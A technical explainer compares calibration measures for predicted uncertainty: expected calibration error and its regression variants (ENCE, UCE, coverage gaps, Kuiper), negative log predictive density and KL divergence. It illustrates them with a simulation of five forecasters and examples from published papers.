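# Calibration metrics for predicted uncertainty: expected calibration error, negative log predictive density and KL divergence compared

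## What a predicted distribution claims and what it can be checked against

Most regression models predict a single number, such as the similarity of two sentences on a scale from 0 to 5 or the quality of a translation. Some instead predict a probability distribution over the possible values, which shows users how uncertain each prediction is. Distributions are harder to evaluate than single numbers. If a model predicts 3.2 and the true value is 3.5, the error is 0.3. But most test sets record only observed values, so they contain no true distribution to compare with the predicted one.

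Three measures are in common use. Expected calibration error (ECE) is an average gap between a model's predicted probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. Negative log predictive density (NLPD), also known as negative log-likelihood, is the average negative log of the density the model assigned to each outcome. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from a reference distribution, such as the spread of several people's ratings of one item. The three measures need different data and assess different qualities, so they can rank the same models differently.

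### From two numbers to a distribution

A regression model that predicts uncertainty usually outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each input, which together define a Gaussian. *Disentangling Uncertainty in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Zerva, Glushkova and colleagues, 2022) obtained them from COMET, a neural network that scores translations, by changing its last layer to output a mean and a log variance instead of a single score. The older Monte Carlo dropout technique runs an unchanged network many times, disabling random units each time, and takes the mean and variance of the resulting scores. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) used a language model as a judge, and rescaled the weights it gave to each possible rating as its next token so that they summed to one, to get a distribution over ratings.

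A model might predict the similarity of two sentences as a Gaussian with a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, written N(3.0, 0.5²). Its density is a bell curve, and the area under the curve between two values is the probability that the outcome lands between them. The curve's height is 0.80 at 3.0 and 0.11 at 4.0. These heights are not probabilities and can exceed 1, as the peak of a Gaussian does when its standard deviation is below about 0.4.

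A quantile is a value below which the outcome falls with a given probability. Here the 10% quantile is 2.36 and the 90% quantile is 3.64, and the range between them is the central 80% interval. Coverage is the share of outcomes in a test set that fall inside their predicted intervals.

*Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2026) points out that some models output only an interval. An interval is enough to check coverage at one level, but computing NLPD requires a density. The notation "±" can also be ambiguous. In *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2021), the 10 in a predicted crime count of 943 ± 10 marks a 95% interval, about two standard deviations, while an error bar elsewhere in the paper is one standard deviation.

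### Calibration and sharpness

A stated probability of 80% is a claim about frequency, so testing it takes many predictions. If the similarity above turns out to be 3.9, outside the 80% interval, the model may still be right, since one outcome in five should fall outside. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the stated events happen. If a model gives 80% intervals for 1,000 sentence pairs, about 800 of the outcomes should lie inside them. More generally, the outcomes should look like random draws from the predictive distributions, as *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) puts it.

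How demanding calibration is depends on which predictions one pools. The strictest version that refers only to forecasts and outcomes is auto-calibration. It requires that, across all inputs for which the model predicts N(3.0, 0.5²), the outcomes follow N(3.0, 0.5²), and likewise for every other distribution the model predicts. A regression model seldom predicts the same distribution twice, and Resin and colleagues call the condition very difficult, if not impossible, to check in regression.

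Average calibration, the usual substitute, pools the whole test set. Chung, Char and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Toolbox*, define it through quantiles. Write Q_p(X) for the p-quantile that the model predicts for a random input X, and Y for the outcome. The model is average-calibrated if

P(Y ≤ Q_p(X)) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

We can estimate the left-hand side from a finite test set by counting how many outcomes fall below their predicted quantiles. About 10% should fall below the predicted 10% quantile, about half below the predicted median, and so on.

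Errors can cancel in a check of average calibration. If a model's 80% intervals cover 95% of the outcomes on one half of the inputs and 65% on the other half, the overall coverage is exactly 80%. Pernot (2023), in *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*, therefore distinguishes two further requirements, which are consistency, or calibration among predictions with the same stated uncertainty, and adaptivity, or calibration among inputs that share some feature, such as sentence length. One of Pernot's synthetic datasets passes the check on average calibration but is not adaptive, because it gives all 5,000 points the same standard deviation although the true noise varies with the input.

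Authors use "calibration" both for a property of a model and for the procedure that improves this property, according to Wibbeke and colleagues, who call the procedure "recalibration". They also count accurate predictions as part of calibration, whereas Bhatt and colleagues call calibration orthogonal to accuracy. Bhatt and colleagues' narrower usage fits the formula above, because a model with very poor point predictions can satisfy it.

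Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distributions are. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes calibration as a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone. For Gaussian predictions, the average standard deviation is an adequate measure of sharpness and can be computed before any outcome is known. A model that assigns a standard deviation of 0.01 to every similarity score is extremely sharp but probably miscalibrated.

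Gneiting and his co-authors base their case for wanting both properties on a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a number μ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees μ and states that second distribution. A "climatological" forecaster, like a meteorologist who quotes only the historical record, ignores μ and always states a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, which is the distribution of all outcomes taken together. Both forecasters got essentially perfect results on the standard check of average calibration, and so did two others whose distributions the researchers had deliberately distorted.

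Gneiting and colleagues advise maximizing sharpness subject to calibration, which works only if the notion of calibration is strong enough. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) shows that for auto-calibrated forecasts, maximizing sharpness is the same as minimizing loss. Average calibration is too weak to guarantee this, and Gneiting and colleagues note that a forecaster can satisfy it while being less spread out than the ideal one. So if two models both have a calibration error near zero, the sharper one is not necessarily better.

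### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule avoids the two-step judgement by grading each distribution against its outcome with one number. Let S(P, y) be the penalty for stating the distribution P when the outcome is y, and suppose that the outcome really follows Q. The rule is proper if

E[S(Q, Y)] ≤ E[S(P, Y)] for all P and Q, where Y follows Q.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the distribution they believe.

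For example, a forecaster might believe the chance of rain is 70%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for rain, 0 for none), so stating 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Stating 0.9 raises it to 0.25. If the penalty is the absolute difference instead, stating 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.42, but stating that rain is certain has an expected penalty of 0.30. The absolute difference is improper because the forecaster can lower the expected penalty by exaggerating.

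The sign convention for scores differs between papers. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats scores as rewards, so its inequality is reversed. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most of the more recent literature treats scores as losses.

NLPD is the average of the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, and it responds to both calibration and sharpness. Gneiting and Raftery show that every proper score has an associated divergence, which is the expected score lost by stating P when Q is true. For the logarithmic score, this is the KL divergence. An ECE built on average calibration is instead computed from counts over a whole test set, and a forecaster that ignores the input can bring it to zero.

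### One outcome, an average, or all the ratings

For a house price or tomorrow's temperature, the reference is a single observed outcome. When the reference is human judgement, several people may rate the same item and disagree. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity*, asked 15 raters how similar in meaning "A man is carrying a canoe with a dog" is to "A dog is carrying a man in a canoe". The ratings ran from 0.0 to 3.5, with a mean of 1.7 and a standard deviation of 1.0. One can check a prediction for this pair against any single rating, the mean, or all 15 ratings.

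Whether a prediction is correct depends on whether it describes individual ratings or their mean. N(1.7, 1.0²) describes the individual ratings fairly well, since its 80% interval runs from 0.42 to 2.98 and contains 11 of the 15. The mean of 15 ratings varies much less. If raters are independent, its standard deviation from one panel to the next is about 1.0/√15, or 0.26, so the same interval would contain practically every panel's mean. If a model that describes individual opinions correctly were checked against a dataset of mean ratings, its intervals would therefore look far too wide.

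A predicted standard deviation may include uncertainty about the average opinion as well as disagreement among people. More training data reduces the first, called epistemic uncertainty, but not the disagreement inherent to the item. Both matter for predicting one rater's answer, but for the mean of a large panel, most of the remaining uncertainty is epistemic. When the predicted standard deviation is compared with the spread of the ratings, any epistemic uncertainty it includes counts as a mismatch.

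| Reference for each item | Canoe example | ECE and NLPD | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One observed outcome | one rating, such as 2.5 | yes | no |
| Mean of several ratings | 1.7 | yes, with the mean as the outcome | no |
| Whole set of ratings | 15 values from 0.0 to 3.5 | yes, rating by rating | yes |

KL divergence needs a reference distribution, which a published mean does not provide. Wang and colleagues observe that the ratings (3, 3, 3, 3, 3) and (2, 4, 2, 4, 3) both average 3.0, though only the second set shows disagreement among raters. Almost all sentence similarity datasets release only the average rating; the exceptions Wang and colleagues found were two biomedical sets of about 100 and 1,000 examples. Earlier work on uncertainty in this task therefore reported only ECE and NLPD. Multiple ratings of the same item are also scarce in translation. Zerva and colleagues computed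 log-likelihoods from one quality score per segment, but could train with a KL objective only on a fairly small scale, because few segments had scores from more than one annotator.

Even a full set of ratings is a sample. Lyu and colleagues use the histogram of an item's ratings as its reference distribution and note that, with finitely many annotators, it may differ from the distribution in the wider population. For sentence pairs with high disagreement, Wang and colleagues found that the mean and standard deviation kept changing until they had about 15 annotators. A reference built from three or four people is therefore rough, and part of any divergence measured against it will be noise from the small number of ratings.

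### Five forecasters

We can't observe the true distribution behind an outcome in real data, but in a simulation we know it. The simulation below extends the example of Gneiting and colleagues by making some inputs harder to predict than others.

Each input has a mean m, drawn at random from N(0, 2²). Half of the inputs are easy, and their outcomes scatter about m with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other half are hard, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Whether an input is easy or hard has nothing to do with m, and the scatter is Gaussian in both cases. Five forecasters state a distribution for every input:

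| Forecaster | For an easy input | For a hard input |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | N(m, 0.5²) | N(m, 1.5²) |
| Pooled | equal mixture of N(m, 0.5²) and N(m, 1.5²) | the same mixture |
| Too-narrow | N(m, 0.25²) | N(m, 0.75²) |
| Too-wide | N(m, 1²) | N(m, 3²) |
| Input-blind | equal mixture of N(0, 2.06²) and N(0, 2.5²) | the same mixture |

The ideal forecaster predicts the true distribution. The pooled forecaster uses the correct m but does not distinguish easy inputs from hard ones, so its standard deviation is 1.12 everywhere, too large for the easy half and too small for the hard half. It resembles Zerva and colleagues' baseline, which assigns the same fixed variance to every translation. The too-narrow forecaster halves every true standard deviation, which makes it overconfident and the sharpest of the five. The too-wide forecaster doubles every true standard deviation. These last two still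 separate easy inputs from hard ones, and multiplying all of either forecaster's standard deviations by a single factor would make it identical to the ideal forecaster.

The input-blind forecaster is the climatological one, predicting the same distribution for every input. That distribution has two components, and the variance of each is the variance of m plus the variance of the scatter: 4 + 0.25 = 4.25 for easy inputs and 4 + 2.25 = 6.25 for hard ones. The components' standard deviations are 2.06 and 2.5, and the overall standard deviation is 2.29.

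The ideal, pooled and input-blind forecasters are all auto-calibrated, so even a perfect test of auto-calibration would pass all three. Among the inputs with a given m, the outcomes follow the pooled mixture, and over all inputs they follow the input-blind one. Resin and colleagues explain more generally that an auto-calibrated forecast is ideal relative to the information contained in the forecast itself. The pooled and input-blind forecasters make full use of their information, but they have less of it than the ideal forecaster.

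## Computing calibration error for classification and regression

Expected calibration error (ECE) comes from classification, where a model predicts a label and the probability that the label is correct. The classification formula is standard, though its value depends on how one groups the predictions. Researchers have adapted ECE to regression in several ways, none of them standard, and their papers often call the results ECE as well.

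### The classification formula

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it predicts. If the classifier is calibrated, about 80% of the labels with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Few predictions have exactly the same confidence, so ECE groups similar ones:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into B bins, for example ten bins of width 0.1, and put each prediction into the bin that contains its confidence.
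2. For each bin b, compute the average confidence, conf(b), and the accuracy, acc(b), which is the share of correct labels.
3. Take the absolute difference between acc(b) and conf(b).
4. Average these gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions, n_b.

With N predictions in total,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|.

Suppose 100 predictions fall into two bins. One bin has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, and 51 of them are correct, so the accuracy is 0.85 and the gap is 0.10. The other has 40 predictions with an average confidence of 0.65, and 28 of them are correct, so the accuracy is 0.70 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

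If all 100 predictions go into a single bin, the average confidence is 0.83, the accuracy is 0.79, and the ECE drops to 0.04. The same model scores better because its overconfidence on one group now partly cancels its underconfidence on the other. Merging bins can never raise the ECE, so coarse bins can make a model look better calibrated than it is. Very fine bins inflate the ECE, because the accuracy in a bin with five predictions is mostly noise, and the absolute value counts noise in either direction as error.

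The position of the bins also affects the calibration error. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) point out that neural classifiers are usually very confident, so one or two equal-width bins near 1 tend to determine the result. They recommend adaptive bins, which all contain the same number of predictions. To test this, they ranked several recalibration methods for an image classifier using 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.59 with adaptive bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins. Adaptive bins made the rankings more stable, but the number of bins still affected which method looked best.

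ECE also ignores the probabilities of all labels except the predicted one, and pools the labels together. On ImageNet, Nixon and colleagues tested histogram binning, which replaces each stated probability with the accuracy observed for similar probabilities on validation data. They applied it to all classes together and to each class separately, and each version did best on the error measure computed the same way. Binning all classes together cut the ECE from 0.067 to 0.015, but the error computed separately for each class fell only from 0.224 to 0.181. That error fell to 0.156 when they binned each class separately, while the ECE rose to 0.083.

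ECE can also be computed without bins, by fitting a smooth curve to the relation between confidence and accuracy. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026) describes a smoothed ECE of this kind, in which a fixed rule sets the amount of smoothing. Small changes in the predictions then cause only small changes in the score, whereas binned ECE can jump when a prediction moves from 0.799 to 0.801 and crosses a bin edge at 0.8.

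ECE depends on the test set, however the bins are chosen. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked language models to judge other models' answers and state their confidence. One judge had an ECE of 0.263 on the JudgeBench benchmark but 0.007 on RewardBench. The judges were more accurate on RewardBench, and a judge that habitually states high confidence is well calibrated on questions it nearly always gets right.

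### Quantile gaps and coverage gaps

A regression model's point prediction is almost never exactly right, so there is no accuracy to set against confidence. In 2018, Kuleshov and colleagues instead turned the quantile check of average calibration into a score. In the notation of Wibbeke and colleagues, one chooses m levels p_1, …, p_m and finds the share of outcomes at or below the predicted quantile for each level:

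p̂_j = (number of test points with F_i(y_i) ≤ p_j) / N.

Here F_i is the model's cumulative distribution function for input i, so F_i(y_i) is the probability the model gave to values up to the outcome. For a Gaussian it is Φ((y_i − μ_i)/σ_i), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. If the model predicts N(3.0, 0.5²) and the outcome is 3.9, the value is Φ(1.8) = 0.96. This outcome lies above the predicted 90% quantile and below the 97% one. Once these N values are available, every p̂_j is a simple count. The score is a weighted sum of squared gaps:

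Σ_j w_j · (p_j − p̂_j)².

When every weight w_j is 1, the sum grows with the number of levels, m. According to Wibbeke and colleagues, Zelikman and colleagues therefore divide the sum by m and take the square root, which keeps the score between 0 and 1.

Cui and colleagues use central intervals instead of one-sided quantiles, and absolute gaps instead of squared ones. If C_j is the share of outcomes inside the predicted central intervals of level p_j, their score is

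(1/m) · Σ_j |p_j − C_j|.

The same N values are enough for this version, because an outcome lies in the central interval of level p when |2F_i(y_i) − 1| ≤ p.

Central intervals can hide a bias in the predicted means. If a model's errors have the right size distribution but every outcome lies above the predicted mean, the central intervals have exactly the right coverage at every level, and the central score is 0. Yet no outcome falls below the predicted median, when half of them should. The sum of squares for one-sided quantiles at levels 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 is 0.85, which is very poor.

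### Coverage scores for the five forecasters

The ideal, pooled and input-blind forecasters from the running example all score 0 on both versions, given unlimited data. The other two misstate every standard deviation by the same factor, and their actual coverage is as follows.

| Central interval | Too-narrow | Too-wide |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26% | 82% |
| 80% | 48% | 99% |
| 90% | 59% | 99.9% |
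| 95% | 67% | 99.99% |

An exact formula gives the average gap over all levels. Suppose the true standard deviation is k times the stated one, so that k = 2 for the too-narrow forecaster and k = 1/2 for the too-wide one. In units of the stated standard deviation, the size of the error is k|Z|, where Z is a standard Gaussian variable. If we pick the level p at random between 0 and 1, the half-width of the central interval follows the distribution of |Z′|, where Z′ is another standard Gaussian variable, independent of Z. The average coverage is therefore the probability that k|Z| ≤ |Z′|. Since the ratio of two independent standard Gaussians follows a Cauchy distribution, this probability is (2/π)·arctan(1/k). The average stated level is 1/2 and the gap has the same sign at every level, so

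mean absolute central gap = |(2/π)·arctan(1/k) − 1/2|.

This is 0.205 for both k = 2 and k = 1/2, so halving every standard deviation gives the same error as doubling it. With one-sided quantiles, each gap is half as large and the average is 0.102.

The symmetry holds only when the gaps are averaged over all levels. Averaging over just the 90% and 95% intervals gives a gap of 0.29 for the too-narrow forecaster and 0.07 for the too-wide one. At levels below about 65%, the too-wide forecaster has the larger gaps.

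Even an evenly spaced grid can break the tie. The sum of squares over the one-sided levels 0.1 to 0.9 is about 0.113 for the too-narrow (overconfident) forecaster and 0.130 for the too-wide one, so the too-narrow forecaster scores slightly better. The spacing of the levels causes this, because the too-narrow forecaster's largest gaps are near the 9% and 91% quantiles, just outside the grid. With 99 levels from 0.01 to 0.99, the two forecasters would score almost the same.

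The pooled forecaster's mean absolute central gap of 0 also depends on using the quantiles of its mixture distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a single Gaussian. If we replaced the mixture with a Gaussian of the same mean and standard deviation, N(m, 1.12²), the gap would rise to about 0.07. Coverage therefore tests the assumed shape of the distribution as well as its width, which matters whenever software stores only a mean and a standard deviation.

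### Comparing stated uncertainty with actual errors

Other measures compare the size of the model's errors with the size its standard deviations imply, instead of using quantiles. They bin the test points by predicted uncertainty, as the classification ECE bins them by confidence.

For the expected normalized calibration error (ENCE), which Levi and colleagues proposed, one usually forms B bins with equal numbers of points. In each bin, RMV(b) is the square root of the mean predicted variance and RMSE(b) is the square root of the mean squared error. Then

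ENCE = (1/B) · Σ_b |RMV(b) − RMSE(b)| / RMV(b).

The uncertainty calibration error (UCE) of Laves and colleagues compares the squared quantities directly, without dividing by the predicted value. Its bins have equal width, and each counts in proportion to its size:

UCE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |MSE(b) − MV(b)|,

where MSE(b) is the mean squared error and MV(b) the mean predicted variance.

Binning by uncertainty reveals errors that cancel in a coverage check. A forecaster that confuses the two kinds of input in the running example would state a standard deviation of 1.5 for the easy inputs and 0.5 for the hard ones. Its mean absolute central gap is about 0.10, half that of the too-narrow forecaster, but its ENCE is 1.33, higher than that of any of the five forecasters.

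| Forecaster | Mean absolute gap, central | Mean absolute gap, one-sided | Sum of squares, nine levels | ENCE | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pooled | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Too-narrow | 0.205 | 0.102 | 0.113 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| Too-wide | 0.205 | 0.102 | 0.130 | 0.5 | 3.75 |
| Input-blind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ENCE and UCE rank the two miscalibrated forecasters in opposite order. The too-narrow forecaster predicts a standard deviation of 0.25 where the typical error is 0.5, and 0.75 where it is 1.5. The gap is 100% of the predicted value in both bins, so its ENCE is 1.0. The too-wide forecaster predicts 1 and 3 for the same bins, so its gap is 50% and its ENCE is 0.5. Because ENCE divides by the predicted uncertainty, a model whose standard deviations are too large can never score above 1, but an overconfident model can score arbitrarily high.

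UCE has the reverse asymmetry. As the stated variance shrinks to zero, UCE rises only to the mean squared error, but it grows without limit as the variance is increasingly overstated. UCE is also in the squared units of the target, so recording outcomes in centimetres instead of metres would multiply it by 10,000 and leave ENCE unchanged. Both metrics use squared errors, so a few outliers can dominate a bin. Harris and colleagues give this as a drawback of ENCE, and Wibbeke and colleagues consider UCE even more susceptible.

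Neither measure assumes a particular shape for the distribution, so neither can detect a wrong shape. The quantile calibration error of Küppers and colleagues combines the two approaches. It bins the points by predicted standard deviation and checks coverage at a chosen level within each bin.

When a model predicts the same standard deviation for every input, as the pooled forecaster does, software that requires equal-sized bins has to split the tied predictions arbitrarily, often in file order. If the file listed all the easy inputs before the hard ones, two bins would separate them exactly, and the pooled forecaster's ENCE would rise from 0 to 0.45. Shuffling the data first avoids this.

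### Different quantities under one name

Papers from 2026 still use these names inconsistently. Harris and colleagues reserve "ECE" for classification and call the sum of squared quantile gaps "coverage calibration error", while Wibbeke and colleagues call the same sum "calibration score". The two papers also use "UCE" for different measures. Wibbeke and colleagues use it for the comparison of variances above, and Harris and colleagues use it for a classification measure that compares a model's error rate with the normalized entropy of its predictions. This entropy is a number between 0 and 1 for how evenly the model spreads its probability over the labels. Harris and colleagues warn against using this measure, citing simulations in which predictions calibrated by design scored as poorly calibrated.

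Two other papers of the same year report an "ECE" for regression that matches none of the formulas above. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first multiplies all uncertainties by a factor fitted on validation data, so its score describes the model after recalibration. It then bins the test points by stated uncertainty and averages the absolute difference between each bin's mean uncertainty and mean error. The score has the units of the target, so it can't be used to compare calibration between tasks. The reported values range from 0.06 to 0.22 for estimating depth in photographs and from 2.26 to 4.19 for the geometry of etched holes in semiconductor wafers.

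This formula also gives misleading scores when the target is a single number. The error of one prediction is then its absolute value, and Gaussian errors have a mean absolute value of only about 0.80 standard deviations. The ideal forecaster in the running example would therefore score 0.20, while one that understated every standard deviation by 20% would score almost 0. The problem largely disappears when each target has many components, as in the wafer data, where Choi and colleagues take the root mean square over 25 of them.

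In *Neuronal Stochastic Attention Circuit (NSAC) for Probabilistic Representation Learning*, Razzaq and Zhao (2026) first divide the absolute error by the predicted standard deviation, giving z = |y − μ|/σ. They convert z to 2Φ(z) − 1, the level of the narrowest central interval that contains the outcome, and sort these levels into ten equal bins. For each bin, they compare the confidence with the share of outcomes that lie closer to μ than the bin's midpoint, and weight the gap by the number of outcomes in the bin. The printed definition compares z itself with the midpoint, which is a probability, so the comparison makes sense only after both are converted to the same scale.

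The weights make a large difference for poorly calibrated models. An unweighted average of central coverage gaps over evenly spaced levels can't exceed 0.5, which is the score when the intervals contain either no outcomes or all of them. In Razzaq and Zhao's version, a severely overconfident model has nearly all its outcomes in the top bin, where the gap is close to 1, and that bin gets nearly all the weight, so the score can exceed 0.5. One baseline in their paper scores 0.91 on data about wear in machine bearings.

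### Why some published values exceed 1

In classification, ECE lies between 0 and 1. *Uncertainty Estimation and Reduction of Pre-trained Models for Text Regression* (Wang, Beck and colleagues, 2022) reports an "expected calibration error" as high as 1.78, using Kuleshov and colleagues' weighted sum of squared gaps. Each squared gap is at most 1, so the sum can exceed 1 only if the weights add up to more than 1.

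Nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 with weight 1 would explain the published values well. Consider a forecaster with practically zero width whose predictions are too high as often as too low. All its quantiles coincide, and half of the outcomes fall below them, so p̂_j is 0.5 at every level. The score is

(0.1 − 0.5)² + (0.2 − 0.5)² + … + (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.60.

If all the outcomes fall on the same side of the predictions, p̂_j is either 0 at every level or 1 at every level, and the score reaches its maximum of 2.85. More generally, when a share q of the outcomes lies below the predictions, the score is 0.60 + 9(q − 0.5)².

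On three translation-quality datasets, Wang, Beck and colleagues tested a model with a mean predicted variance of 0.005. It scored between 0.52 and 0.73, near the 0.60 of an unbiased forecaster whose intervals have no width. Another model, with a variance of about 0.06, scored between 1.76 and 1.78 on the same datasets. If we treat the width of its intervals as negligible, a score of 1.78 means about 86% of outcomes fell on the same side of the predictions. So a value far above 0.60 on this scale suggests biased means as well as overconfidence, and widening the intervals would fix only part of the problem.

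On the same scale, the too-narrow forecaster's 0.113 looks small because squaring shrinks moderate gaps, but its 80% intervals contain only 48% of the outcomes. Its root-mean-square gap is √(0.113/9), or 0.11, and its average central gap is 0.205.

### What a perfect model scores on a finite test set

All the scores of 0 so far assume unlimited data. On a finite test set, even the ideal forecaster scores above 0, because the observed frequencies fluctuate and taking absolute values or squares turns fluctuations in either direction into positive error.

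If the model is calibrated and the N outcomes are independent, the number that fall below the p-quantile follows a binomial distribution. The observed share then has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/N).

At the 80% level, the standard error is 0.04 for 100 test points and 0.013 for 1,000. So 76% coverage of an 80% interval on 100 points is not evidence of miscalibration. The same formula applies to central intervals. If the test points are related, for example because many sentences come from one document, the true standard error is larger.

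We can use this formula to calculate a perfect model's expected scores. A Gaussian variable's mean absolute deviation is about 0.80 of its standard deviation, and the average of √(p(1 − p)) over all levels is π/8, so the expected mean absolute gap is about 0.31/√N. The expected sum of squared gaps over nine levels is the sum of p(1 − p)/N, which is 1.65/N.

For ENCE, each bin contains N/B points. With Gaussian errors, the RMSE of n points has a relative standard error of about 1/√(2n). Multiplying by 0.80 and substituting n = N/B gives an expected ENCE of about √(B/(πN)). This agrees with a warning from earlier work, repeated by Harris and colleagues, that ENCE grows with the square root of the number of bins for well-calibrated models.

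| Expected score of a perfect model | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute gap | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Sum of squares, nine levels | 0.017 | 0.0017 | 0.0002 |
| ENCE, 10 bins | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| ENCE, 50 bins | too few points | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Like ENCE, the binned classification ECE grows with the number of bins even when the classifier is perfectly calibrated. For such a classifier with 1,000 predictions, all at a confidence of about 0.8, the expected ECE is about 0.03 with ten equally filled bins and 0.07 with fifty. Averaged coverage gaps don't get noisier as levels are added, because every level uses all N points, but an unnormalized sum of the gaps does get larger.

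Simulation gives the corresponding figure for any formula. It keeps the model's predictions, replaces each real outcome with a random draw from the model's own distribution for that input, and computes the score. Repeating this a few hundred times shows the range of scores the model would get if it were perfectly calibrated. If the real score lies within that range, the test set gives no evidence of miscalibration.

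A score can also be suspiciously low. On a benchmark of simulated robot-arm movements, Razzaq and Zhao report an ECE of 0.0001 for the deep evidential regression baseline. Even if all 8,192 points in the dataset were in the test set, a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected mean absolute gap of about 0.0035, 35 times higher. Razzaq and Zhao doubt that the value reflects genuine calibration. They note that this baseline does far worse than its competitors on the continuous ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule, with 0.80 against about 0.10 for most of the others.

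### The Kuiper statistic

The Kuiper statistic avoids bins by adding up the errors in order of confidence. Sort the predictions from least to most confident, and let S_j be the confidence of the j-th prediction and R_j its result, 1 if correct and 0 if not. Compute the running totals

C_k = (1/N) · Σ_{j ≤ k} (R_j − S_j), with C_0 = 0,

and subtract the smallest total from the largest. For a calibrated model the totals wander around 0 like a random walk. Over any stretch of confidences where the model is overconfident they fall steadily, and where it is underconfident they rise. The statistic is the largest net miscalibration over any unbroken range of confidences.

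It is above 0 even for a perfect model, but by less than a finely binned ECE. For the classifier above, with 1,000 predictions and a confidence of about 0.8, the random-walk approximation gives an expected value of 0.02. Alternating stretches of over- and underconfidence can cancel, so the statistic is better at finding broad patterns than narrow ones.

Radharapu and colleagues made Kuiper their main measure because they consider it more stable than ECE, which they computed with bins of width 0.1. They multiply each term of the Kuiper statistic by the confidence S_j, so that errors among confident judgements count for more. The two measures mostly agreed, but they disagreed in one test of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge on human preferences between answers. The judge's confidence was estimated either from how often ten repeated judgements agreed or with a linear probe, a small model that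 takes the judge's internal activations as input. Repeated judgements had the better Kuiper statistic, 0.048 against 0.066, and the probe had the better ECE, 0.077 against 0.083. The confidence weighting may explain some of this disagreement, so reports of a Kuiper value also need to state its weights.

For regression, the classical form of the statistic uses one-sided quantiles. It adds the largest amount by which the observed share exceeds p to the largest amount by which it falls short of p, over all levels p. It doesn't require choosing a grid of levels, and the too-narrow and too-wide forecasters both score 0.32. However, a forecaster that predicts zero width scores 1 whether its errors are balanced or all on one side, so the statistic can't distinguish those two cases, although the sum of squares can.

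## Computing negative log predictive density

Calibration errors compare predictions and outcomes only after pooling many of them. Negative log predictive density (NLPD) instead scores each prediction against its own outcome and then averages the scores. For N test inputs with outcomes y_i and predicted densities p_i,

NLPD = −(1/N) · Σ_i log p_i(y_i).

Lower values are better, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If a model predicts N(3.0, 0.5²) for the similarity of two sentences and the outcome is 3.0, the density there is 0.80 and the loss is 0.23 nats. If the outcome is 3.9, the density is 0.16 and the loss is 1.85 nats.

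For a continuous target, the predictive density can exceed 1, so the loss can be negative and has no lower limit. A loss of 0 therefore has no special meaning. Lightning UQ Box's software guide, *Evaluation of Predictive Uncertainty*, wrongly describes the density as if it were a probability, lying between 0 and 1, with a value near 1 meaning near-certainty.

### The Gaussian formula

For a Gaussian with mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i, the loss is

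−log p_i(y_i) = ½ log 2π + log σ_i + (y_i − μ_i)² / (2σ_i²).

The constant ½ log 2π is 0.919. The term log σ_i penalizes wide predictions whatever the outcome. In the last term, the error is divided by σ_i, squared and halved, so the same error adds more to the total when σ_i is small.

Widening a prediction lowers the error penalty and raises the width penalty. *Deep Learning-Based Metamodeling of Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2026) explains that the width penalty keeps a network trained on this loss from assigning large variances everywhere. For a single prediction, the loss is lowest when σ equals the size of the error. With a mean of 3.0 and an outcome of 3.9, the loss is 1.85 at σ = 0.5, 1.31 at σ = 0.9 and 1.71 at σ = 2. If many predictions share one σ, their average loss is lowest when σ equals the root mean square of their errors.

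### Why the true distribution scores best

Suppose the outcome Y follows the density q and a model states p. The extra expected loss from stating p instead of q is

E[−log p(Y)] − E[−log q(Y)] = −E[log(p(Y)/q(Y))].

For any positive number t, log t ≤ t − 1, and the two sides are equal only at t = 1. Substituting p(Y)/q(Y) for t gives

E[log(p(Y)/q(Y))] ≤ E[p(Y)/q(Y)] − 1.

The expectation on the right is the integral of q · (p/q), which is the total probability that p assigns to the region where q is positive. It can't exceed 1, so the right-hand side is at most 0 and the extra loss is never negative. This extra loss is the KL divergence. It is zero only when p and q are the same distribution, which makes the log score strictly proper. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) adds the technical condition that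 the true distribution's own expected loss is finite.

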